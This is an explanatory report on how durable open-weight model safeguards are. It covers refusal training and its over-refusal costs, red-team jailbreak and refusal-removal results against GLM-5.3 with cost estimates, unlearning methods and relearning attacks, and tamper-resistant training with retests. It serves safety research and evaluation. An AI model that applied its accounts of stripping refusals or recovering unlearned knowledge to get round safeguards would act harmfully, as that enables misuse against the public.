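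The short refusals may have taught the model to think less about everything. This would fit the results of *RealSafe-R1* and *STAR-1*, whose training examples kept the long reasoning and did little damage. A developer can therefore avoid most of the damage by using better examples, but might not manage this when rushing to fix a model after an alarming discovery.

Performance lost in the repair affects who switches to the repaired version. An engineer who uses a model to check calculations does not want harmful answers from it, but would have good reason to keep the original if the repair halved its accuracy. If honest owners keep the original for this reason, the repair will not reach the people it could have helped.

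Unnecessary refusals have a similar effect, and they are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a repaired model refuses 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will refuse 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. More than 99 per cent of the requests it refuses will be harmless, and some of the people who made them will look for a version that refuses less.

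Refusals can also hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026, leading American models refused to help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Analysing an attack involves many of the same questions as planning one, and a model has no way to verify who is asking them.

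### What GLM-5.2 refused

GLM-5.2 is also an example of how uneven refusals can be when nobody has tampered with the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

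CAISI also gave the model ten practical tasks with no openly malicious purpose. In each, the model had up to 300 steps to turn a known flaw in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its refusals evidently depended more on how a request was worded than on what the model would be doing. A professional security tester would want the model to help with such tasks, but a criminal can request the same work in equally neutral terms.

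CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because its tests covered only what people could do by writing prompts.

### Two weeks of work on GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which it had made by training GLM-5.2 further without changing its design. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. Z.ai offered access through its own service but withheld the weights.

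Z.ai planned to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards before the open release, which it expected to take about two weeks. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

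The training is the only one of these measures that is included in the weights. Z.ai acknowledged in its launch announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, Axios reports.

The weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model had 94,403 downloads by 2 September, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, had 441,348. noze also reports that the larger model's licence expressly allows users to fine-tune it and produce new versions, and that the one added condition applies to businesses that sell access to the model. The licence therefore gave Z.ai little basis for objecting if someone published a version with weaker refusals.

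### What Anthropic found

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on.

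*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried three techniques, with 50 trials of each variant, and that the model complied in 64, 92 and 100 per cent of trials. The least successful technique relied only on what the user wrote, and the most successful required access to the weights. With 50 trials, the true rate for the least successful could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 77 per cent, but even 50 per cent would be a poor result for a safeguard.

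Anthropic tried the text-only technique on Claude, and Claude refused. The other two techniques were impossible because they require control that Anthropic's service does not give customers. The results therefore show that Claude is harder for an outsider to misuse, but not that its trained refusals would last any longer than GLM-5.3's if someone stole its weights.

Anthropic also tried removing the refusals from the weights, which took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400, at $2 an hour. It estimated that a team with experience of such work would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200. The model refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2 and 12 per cent afterwards. Its performance on science questions did not drop.

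These prices cover the computing used to modify the model, but not the salaries of the people who did the work or the cost of running the finished model. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights and needs data-centre hardware, so an attacker with a laptop would also have to rent machines to run it. However, most people who want a modified version don't have to make it. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

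Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor that customers can run without paying Anthropic. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machines, points out that Anthropic does not mention Z.ai's two-week delay and ends its post by asking governments to test the model's successors. The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is also harsh for a model that refused more than nine in ten clearly harmful requests when nobody tried to get around its training.

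There are still good reasons to believe the main result. CAISI, which does not sell models, had already warned that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves. OpenAI and Thinking Machines would benefit if trained refusals were durable, but both assumed in their risk assessments that the refusals were not. The exact price is less certain because it comes from one company's attempt and one estimate, but a ransomware gang could still afford it if it were ten times higher.

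The result does not show that Z.ai's precautions were insincere or useless. The delay gave selected security partners two weeks to use the model to find and fix flaws before everyone else could download it. It also gave Z.ai time to test the model and a chance to decide against releasing it. But a stranger needed only days to publish a version without whatever refusals Z.ai had added during the delay.

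### Who benefits from restored refusals

Many people who run a model want its refusals as much as the developer does. A school that gives pupils a homework assistant does not want it to explain how to build weapons, and a company with a customer chatbot does not want it to encourage self-harm. These organisations control the weights but leave the safeguards in place. Their pupils and customers can only type into the chat window, so even a fairly shallow refusal will stop most harmful answers. If the original model had no refusals, a repaired version could prevent a great deal of harm, provided the organisation installs it and does not accidentally weaken it in later fine-tuning.

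Training can also protect the person who runs the model from outsiders. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document for an AI agent to read and obey. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI's software refined attacks over many attempts, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. The attacker in these cases has no access to the weights, and the owner has good reason to keep the model's resistance intact.

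Refusals are less reliable against a user who is willing to try again. If GLM-5.3 complied with a particular wording 64 per cent of the time, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried three times would have a 95 per cent chance of success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses a request once may be more likely to refuse it again. Still, trying again takes no technical skill, and someone running the model privately has no account that a provider could close.

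Refusals do very little to stop people who are prepared to find or pay for a modified version of a model, and they failed to do so even in the unusually favourable case of GLM-5.3. Z.ai trained the model to refuse before it released the weights, so no unprotected original was publicly available. In the earlier formula, *s*, the share of would-be misusers who can get only the protected version, was one at release. The safeguard failed because *r*, the share who can regain the capability anyway, rose towards one as soon as modified copies appeared. When a developer adds refusals to a model that is already public without them, an attacker doesn't even have to pay the $1,200, because they can use the original, which was never trained to refuse.

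## Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights

Anthropic could strip GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars because the knowledge they withheld was still in the weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge, so that even someone who gets past the refusals can't use it. Many unlearned models fail questions they used to answer, but most can answer those questions again after a little more training. The more durable methods amount to retraining much or all of the model.

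### Hidden or gone

Some methods called unlearning don't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, includes methods that alter a model's input or its internal signals while it runs. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave these methods out.

Even a change to the weights may hide knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and its developer makes it unlearn the year. If the information is really gone, the new weights should look the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would if the true year had been 1949. With *Y* for the answer, θ for the original weights and *U* for the unlearning process, the condition is

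*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means nobody could work out the year from the weights by any method.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They choose facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and use an unlearning method to try to remove them all from the model. Then they retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and question it about the remaining fifth. The retraining material does not contain those answers, so a model that had lost them could only guess. If the model does better than guessing, the answers were still in its weights after unlearning.

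Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They then retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that preserved the model's general performance. Complete removal would give a much lower rate. If the original model scored 70 per cent, for example, a model that had lost all the facts would have a recovery rate of about 36 per cent, because guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy.

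The unlearning methods did better on invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent on these birthdays. Researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on what a model learned in pretraining.

The test can prove that knowledge is still in the model, but not that it has been removed. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because retraining on some facts would not uncover the others.

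### How RMU works

Much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues, who describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), spent more than $200,000 developing it with experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about actual weapons could help an attacker, so the experts wrote questions about neighbouring subjects and earlier steps. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because building a weapon also requires combining many pieces of knowledge in the right order.

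The same project produced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later researchers have often used as a baseline. The developer needs a forget set of text about the dangerous subject, such as papers on enhancing viruses, and a retain set of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer also keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.

Training then adjusts the weights of a few layers to reduce a loss with two terms. For one layer, leaving out the scaling that some versions add, the loss is

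loss = ‖*h*(*F*) − *c*·*u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(*R*) − *h*₀(*R*)‖²

*F* is a passage from the forget set, and *R* is one from the retain set. When the model processes a passage, the layer produces a list of numbers, *h*, and the same layer in the unchanged copy produces *h*₀. The direction *u* is chosen at random and fixed at the start, and *c* sets how far to push *h* in that direction. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance.

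The forget term, on the left, is smallest when every dangerous passage produces the same meaningless signal, *c*·*u*. Later layers then receive little usable information, so the model answers badly. The retain term is smallest when ordinary text produces the same signals as before. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. A high α protects the model's other abilities but weakens the forgetting.

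RMU works well when judged by the model's answers. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. This version scored 29.9 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, close to guessing, compared with 64.4 per cent for the original. Its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent.

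The small drop in the general score can hide larger losses in related subjects. Li and colleagues saw this with an early version of the method, which pushed the model's signals towards those of a novice instead of in a random direction. Scores held up in college biology and computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out a dangerous answer. It succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. But the search changed only the prompt, and someone with a downloaded copy can also change the weights. Li and colleagues designed their unlearning method mainly for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it before serving the model.

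### How little training brings the answers back

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten examples from a retain set, which by design excluded the knowledge that WMDP tests. Its score on the biology questions rose from 29.9 to 61.6 per cent, recovering about 92 per cent of the points lost to unlearning. In another experiment, they altered the model's internal signals as it ran, without changing its weights. The score reached 64.7 per cent, slightly higher than the original model's. Because this experiment involved no training, the knowledge must have come from the unlearned weights.

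The researchers also gave another copy of Zephyr-7B ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. Further training on ten examples then raised its score from 27.9 to 57.0 per cent. RMU damaged the model's general abilities less than the refusal training did, but it was no harder to undo.

Other methods have the same weakness. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model against 11 attacks meant to recover the biology knowledge. The table gives results for the original model and four of the methods. Scores are percentages except for conversation, which is out of ten.

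| Model | Biology score before tampering | Biology score after the most effective tampering | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |

No fine-tuning run used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points. Some runs used papers on the dangerous subjects, so the model may have learned a little from them, but so few examples are unlikely to account for rises of 30 to 47 points. Only TAR, a method built to resist fine-tuning, kept the score as low as 36 per cent, and the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

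The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) did better on Deeb and Roger's test. The paper attributes the failures of earlier methods to the fact that they mostly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, which retraining easily restores. The new method also alters weaker patterns. After retraining, the new model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was markedly lower than with earlier methods, and the model kept its general abilities. This is encouraging, but RMU also looked robust until other researchers designed tests around its particular weaknesses.

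*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, November 2026) reports on a broad search for a method that a developer could use after finding a dangerous capability. The method had to remove the capability, survive tampering and leave neighbouring skills intact. None of the methods they tried did all three. Some of their RMU models became much worse at completing sentences about geography, but when each possible answer was put to those models as a yes-or-no question, the true one always ranked as the most likely. A developer who had tested only sentence completion would have thought that much of the knowledge was gone.

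Proud and Fram also found that saving a repaired model can partly undo the repair. Developers usually publish weights with fewer digits than training software keeps, so if training changes a weight by less than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, rounding can return it to its old value. In two of their early experiments, the effect of gentle unlearning was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved file than in the model during training. A developer therefore has to test the exact file that users will download.

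### Copying the answers into a fresh network

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why unlearned knowledge returns so quickly. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost the same outputs on text in both languages. When they then taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

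The researchers also trained a network that started from random weights to imitate the English-only model. It gave the same outputs too, but learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The bilingual model had kept some knowledge of Korean in its weights that did not appear in its answers, while the new network had none to recover. Training a model to give the right outputs is therefore not enough to remove what it knows, even when the imitation is nearly perfect.

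This suggested a way to make unlearning last. A developer makes a model unlearn the dangerous subject by an ordinary method, then trains a new network to imitate that model's outputs. This kind of training is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new network mostly doesn't acquire the knowledge still hidden in the old model's weights. In Lee and colleagues' tests with Korean and with multiplication and division, distilled models relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning.

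Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − *m*) × unlearned weights + *m* × *b* × random numbers

The number *m* runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them completely, and *b* sets the size of the random numbers. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. With a larger *m*, the forgotten skill returns more slowly, but the repair takes more training. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, since the developer did not have to find every dangerous document.

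Those results come from very small models and simple skills. On the WMDP questions, with a Google model of about 2 billion weights, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's general score was 4.88 per cent lower. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as Google used in pretraining. They expect a developer with the original data and more computing power to do better, but an outside group trying to repair somebody else's model would usually have neither.

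### Leaving the material out from the start

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never teaching it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on subjects related to biological weapons. Their software searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and went into the training data. In one version, the researchers discarded the rest. In another, for the last stage of training, they ran a small AI classifier on the flagged documents and kept those it labelled harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

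The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions without answer options, they did no better than chance. They still substantially resisted relearning the material after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subjects. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps at most.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text also did not increase their dangerous knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking (listed in the table above as representation rerouting), so someone could undo that safeguard by accident.

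Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model did help in one way, by largely stopping the model from using dangerous information in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text. They also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

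Newer work suggests that the figure of 300 million tokens does not apply everywhere. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, trained models with up to about a billion weights on the rest, and measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For the largest filtered model, 100,000 tokens were enough, roughly the length of a novel.

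The gap between 100,000 and 300 million arises partly because the two groups measured different things. One measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it knew particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological weapons, so more of it probably remains in the text after filtering. Still, developers cannot assume that filtering will give as much protection for every subject as O'Brien and colleagues found for biological weapons.

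Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression to the filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical text they had removed. At the largest size, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised it only to 150,000. The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model to about 20-fold in the largest. But an attacker would still need only about 0.01 per cent as many tokens as the developer used to pretrain the largest model.

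Filtering whole documents out of the training data wastes good text, because harmless documents often contain a few unwanted words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. Glarou and Jaggi found that token filtering took somewhat more fine-tuning to overcome than document filtering, but far less than their own method.

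Developers already filter the training data of some specialised models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from biology. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The data for ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Nobody had yet tested how well filtering in biological models withstands tampering.

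### Why a finished model cannot be filtered

Deleting documents from the training data does not change the weights of a model that has already been trained. During training, each document slightly changes billions of weights, and the effect of each training step depends on all the steps before it. No known method can exactly subtract a document's influence from a large language model afterwards. To get the benefit of filtering, the developer has to filter the text and train the model again.

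Retraining costs far more than ordinary unlearning. Repeating the larger gpt-oss model's 2.1 million hours of chip time would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that Anthropic assumed for GLM-5.3, not counting staff or failed attempts. Filtering the text would add less than 1 per cent if the proportion reported in *Deep Ignorance* held. Distillation would take 1.3 to 1.7 million hours, or 60 to 80 per cent of the chip time for retraining. An RMU run takes only hundreds of training steps on a small collection of text.

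Few outsiders could pay for retraining, and most could not attempt it because they do not have the original training text. The developer has the text but may have little reason to retrain. Retraining would take months and millions of dollars, and would produce a model about as capable as the old one but without the dangerous knowledge, while copies of the old one would still be in circulation. A company with that much money would probably rather build a better model and filter its training data from the start.

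### When the dangerous skill is also the useful one

Removing knowledge is easier to justify when few people need it. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, but thousands of security professionals look for software flaws to fix. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's other abilities.

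For cybersecurity, they suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved professionals. This works when a company runs the models on its own servers, but not after an open release.

Unlearning can also worsen answers to harmless questions. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, a model may learn to give bad answers to questions that contain words from the forget set. A hospital technician who asks how to protect a network from ransomware could get a worse answer because the question contains the word "ransomware".

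Proud and Fram tested how well unlearning can separate related skills. They tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl while keeping its ability in Python and Bash. The model had 8 billion weights, and they measured each skill by running the programs it wrote. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent within six training steps. Such a sudden drop would make it hard for a developer to stop at the right moment.

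The researchers then tried to stop five new runs at a chosen level of Perl loss, but three damaged Bash too much before reaching that level. So did all five runs in another set, even though the researchers had added Bash programs to the retain set. Editing a single layer removed about half of the model's Perl ability in all five runs without exceeding the limits on damage to other skills. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. Perl is only a stand-in, and the model was small, but the skills of finding a flaw and fixing it probably overlap even more than two programming languages do.

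Skill at finding software flaws is also hard to filter out of training data, because it draws on a general understanding of how programs work, which a model can pick up from almost any text about code. A developer who filtered out all of that text would end up with a model that could not program. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

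GLM-5.3 gained some of its skill at finding flaws when Z.ai rewarded it for finding them, so filtering the pretraining text would not have prevented those gains. Z.ai could have left out the rewards, but the model would then have been less useful to the security teams that wanted it.

It is harder to check whether a model has lost a skill than whether it has lost a fact. Deeb and Roger's test depends on facts that can't be inferred from one another, but practising some programming tasks makes a model better at others. If a model regained a skill after retraining, nobody could tell whether the skill had been hidden or learned again. Researchers can measure only how much effort it takes to bring such a skill back.

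## Safeguards built to resist fine-tuning

A few steps of fine-tuning undo the effects of ordinary refusal training and most unlearning methods. Researchers have therefore tried to train models so that later training on harmful material fails or takes much longer. Several of these safeguards slow attackers under the conditions their designers tested, but most of the protection disappeared when other researchers changed those conditions. Some of the remaining protection came from damage to the model.

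### A matter of degree

Tamper resistance is a matter of degree, because someone with enough money and data can always train a new model with no safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows which tools and how much time the claim covers.

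A claim about a model needs the same kind of detail. It should include the attacker's budget, usually in training steps, the data and methods the attacker may use, and how much general ability the model must keep before and after the attack. A developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers, but the model would be useless. Likewise, an attack that stops a model from refusing requests but leaves it unable to write a coherent sentence gives the attacker very little.

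Qi and colleagues also distinguish safety from security. In their terms, a safeguard helps with safety if ordinary users rarely remove it by accident, but it provides security only if no attacker within the stated limits can remove it. An average over many attacks may be enough to judge safety, but security depends on the most effective attack, because an attacker will use that one.

### Training against simulated attacks

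Most of the independent tests include TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights. They began with an unlearning method that turns the model's internal signals on dangerous text into noise. They then repeated the following steps 750 times:

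1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, measure how well the copy predicts dangerous text that it has not just trained on.
3. Calculate which change to the starting weights would have made the attack less successful.
4. Calculate which change to the starting weights would best preserve the model's performance on ordinary text.
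5. Apply both changes to the starting weights and discard the copy.

The objective has two levels, because the attacker's training takes place inside the defender's. Let θ stand for the starting weights and *A*(θ) for the weights that an attacker reaches by fine-tuning from θ. On the inner level, the attacker changes the weights to predict dangerous text better. On the outer level, the defender chooses θ to minimise

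λ₁ × E[*T*(*A*(θ))] + λ₂ × *R*(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks. *T* is low when the attacked copy still does badly on dangerous text. *R* is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal signals on that text have barely changed. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two aims, and Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biology.

To calculate the best change to θ exactly, the defender would have to trace its effect through every step of the attack, which takes too much computation with billions of weights. TAR instead assumes that the attack would move any nearby starting weights by the same amount as it moved the current ones. The defender can then take a change that would weaken the attacked copy and apply it directly to the starting weights.

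The choice of *T* matters a lot. An earlier method rewarded the defender for increasing the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell. TAR instead rewards the defender when the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, which amounts to guessing. By the end of training, the simulated attacks failed at every step.

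### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The dangerous-subject scores come from the WMDP questions and the general scores from unrelated MMLU subjects. Guessing on the WMDP questions gives 25 per cent.

| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | General score, undefended | General score, TAR |
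|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On average, TAR kept scores on dangerous knowledge far lower than RMU did. It also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points. But it clearly failed against some attacks. In biology, six of the 26 attacks raised the score above 50 per cent, and the most effective raised it to 68 per cent, almost as high as the undefended model's.

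The developer can fix some of these weaknesses before release, but only for attacks it has thought of. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one kind of successful attack to those they simulated, the average score after attacks of that kind fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent with the ordinary model. Before any attack, the TAR model's conversation score was 6.3 out of ten, while the ordinary model's was 8.1.

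Owners can still adapt a TAR model to harmless purposes. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biology-protected model's economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score on dangerous biology rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. However, when TAR withstands an attack, the model also loses much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that an honest user could ruin their own model this way if their data happened to include text on the protected subject.

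### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The abstract of the first version of the TAR paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and the text reports resistance for up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, the abstract says hundreds of steps, and the paper assumes an attacker who stops at about 500.

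Between the two versions, the team corrected two problems, one of them in the training data. The text meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities contained a good deal of the dangerous material, so training protected some of the knowledge it should have removed. Qi and colleagues found that, without any tampering, the original TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions in the standard test format but more than 45 per cent in its usual chat format. This gap disappeared after the team cleaned the data and retrained the model.

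The other problem was a bug that made a widely used software library ignore the researchers' instructions for shuffling the data, so the test attacks presented their examples in orders the model had already seen during training. Once the bug was fixed, attacks of 1,000 steps succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Tamirisa and colleagues report that the model still consistently resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps.

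### Other ways to make fine-tuning fail

TAR is one of many such methods. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort 15 of them into two strategies, anchoring and self-destruction. Anchoring makes it hard for the model to learn harmful behaviour. RepNoise, for example, pushes the model's internal signals on harmful answers towards random noise, while Vaccine disturbs those signals as it teaches refusals, so that the refusals survive later disturbance. Booster simulates a single harmful training step and penalises the progress that step makes. Self-destruction lets harmful training proceed but tries to make it wreck the model. SEAM arranges the weights so that training towards harmful answers also reduces general competence. CTRAP trains the model so that, after a simulated harmful step, it answers ordinary questions with only an error message. As with TAR, an owner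 with a few harmful examples in their data could trigger the collapse by accident.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues tested the models published by the designers of RepNoise and TAR, using the designers' own code for the main tests. In the original RepNoise experiments, the attack data always came in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled it and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

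They also repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks on TAR, again five times each. According to the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60 per cent at least once. A slightly different training schedule, which the original tests had not covered, consistently recovered most of the score.

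A defence that fails some of the time gives little protection against someone who can try again. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, an attacker who runs it five times has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten runs raise that chance to 89 per cent. The attacker faces no limit on attempts, and failed attempts alert nobody.

Qi and colleagues also criticise how TAR's designers averaged their first set of results. Of the 28 attacks in the average, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. The two most effective attacks made up only 2 of the 28, although an attacker would choose one of them.

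Their wider tests found much more damage than the general-knowledge score had suggested. The corrected TAR model scored 4.8 per cent on school mathematics problems, down from 74.4 per cent for the original, and 21.1 per cent on programming, down from 54.7. It often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects (18.8 per cent on one test, up from 4.3). A multiple-choice test like MMLU can miss much of this because the model only has to rank four letters, not write anything.

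The shorter claim of 500 steps also held at only one of the five learning rates, which set the size of each update, tested in a later study. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models protected by ten earlier methods and counted the steps until the biology score passed 60 per cent. TAR lasted about 510 steps at the lowest rate, but only 66 to 126 at the other four. RMU lasted 23 to 40 steps at those four rates, so TAR held out perhaps two to four times as long. RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to design, did no better than RMU.

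### Comparing defences on one scale

Designers of different defences have used different attacks, datasets and scores, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences already added. For each combination of model and attack, the software tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the most harmful result that did not lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. An automated grader rated how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were, from 0 to 1.

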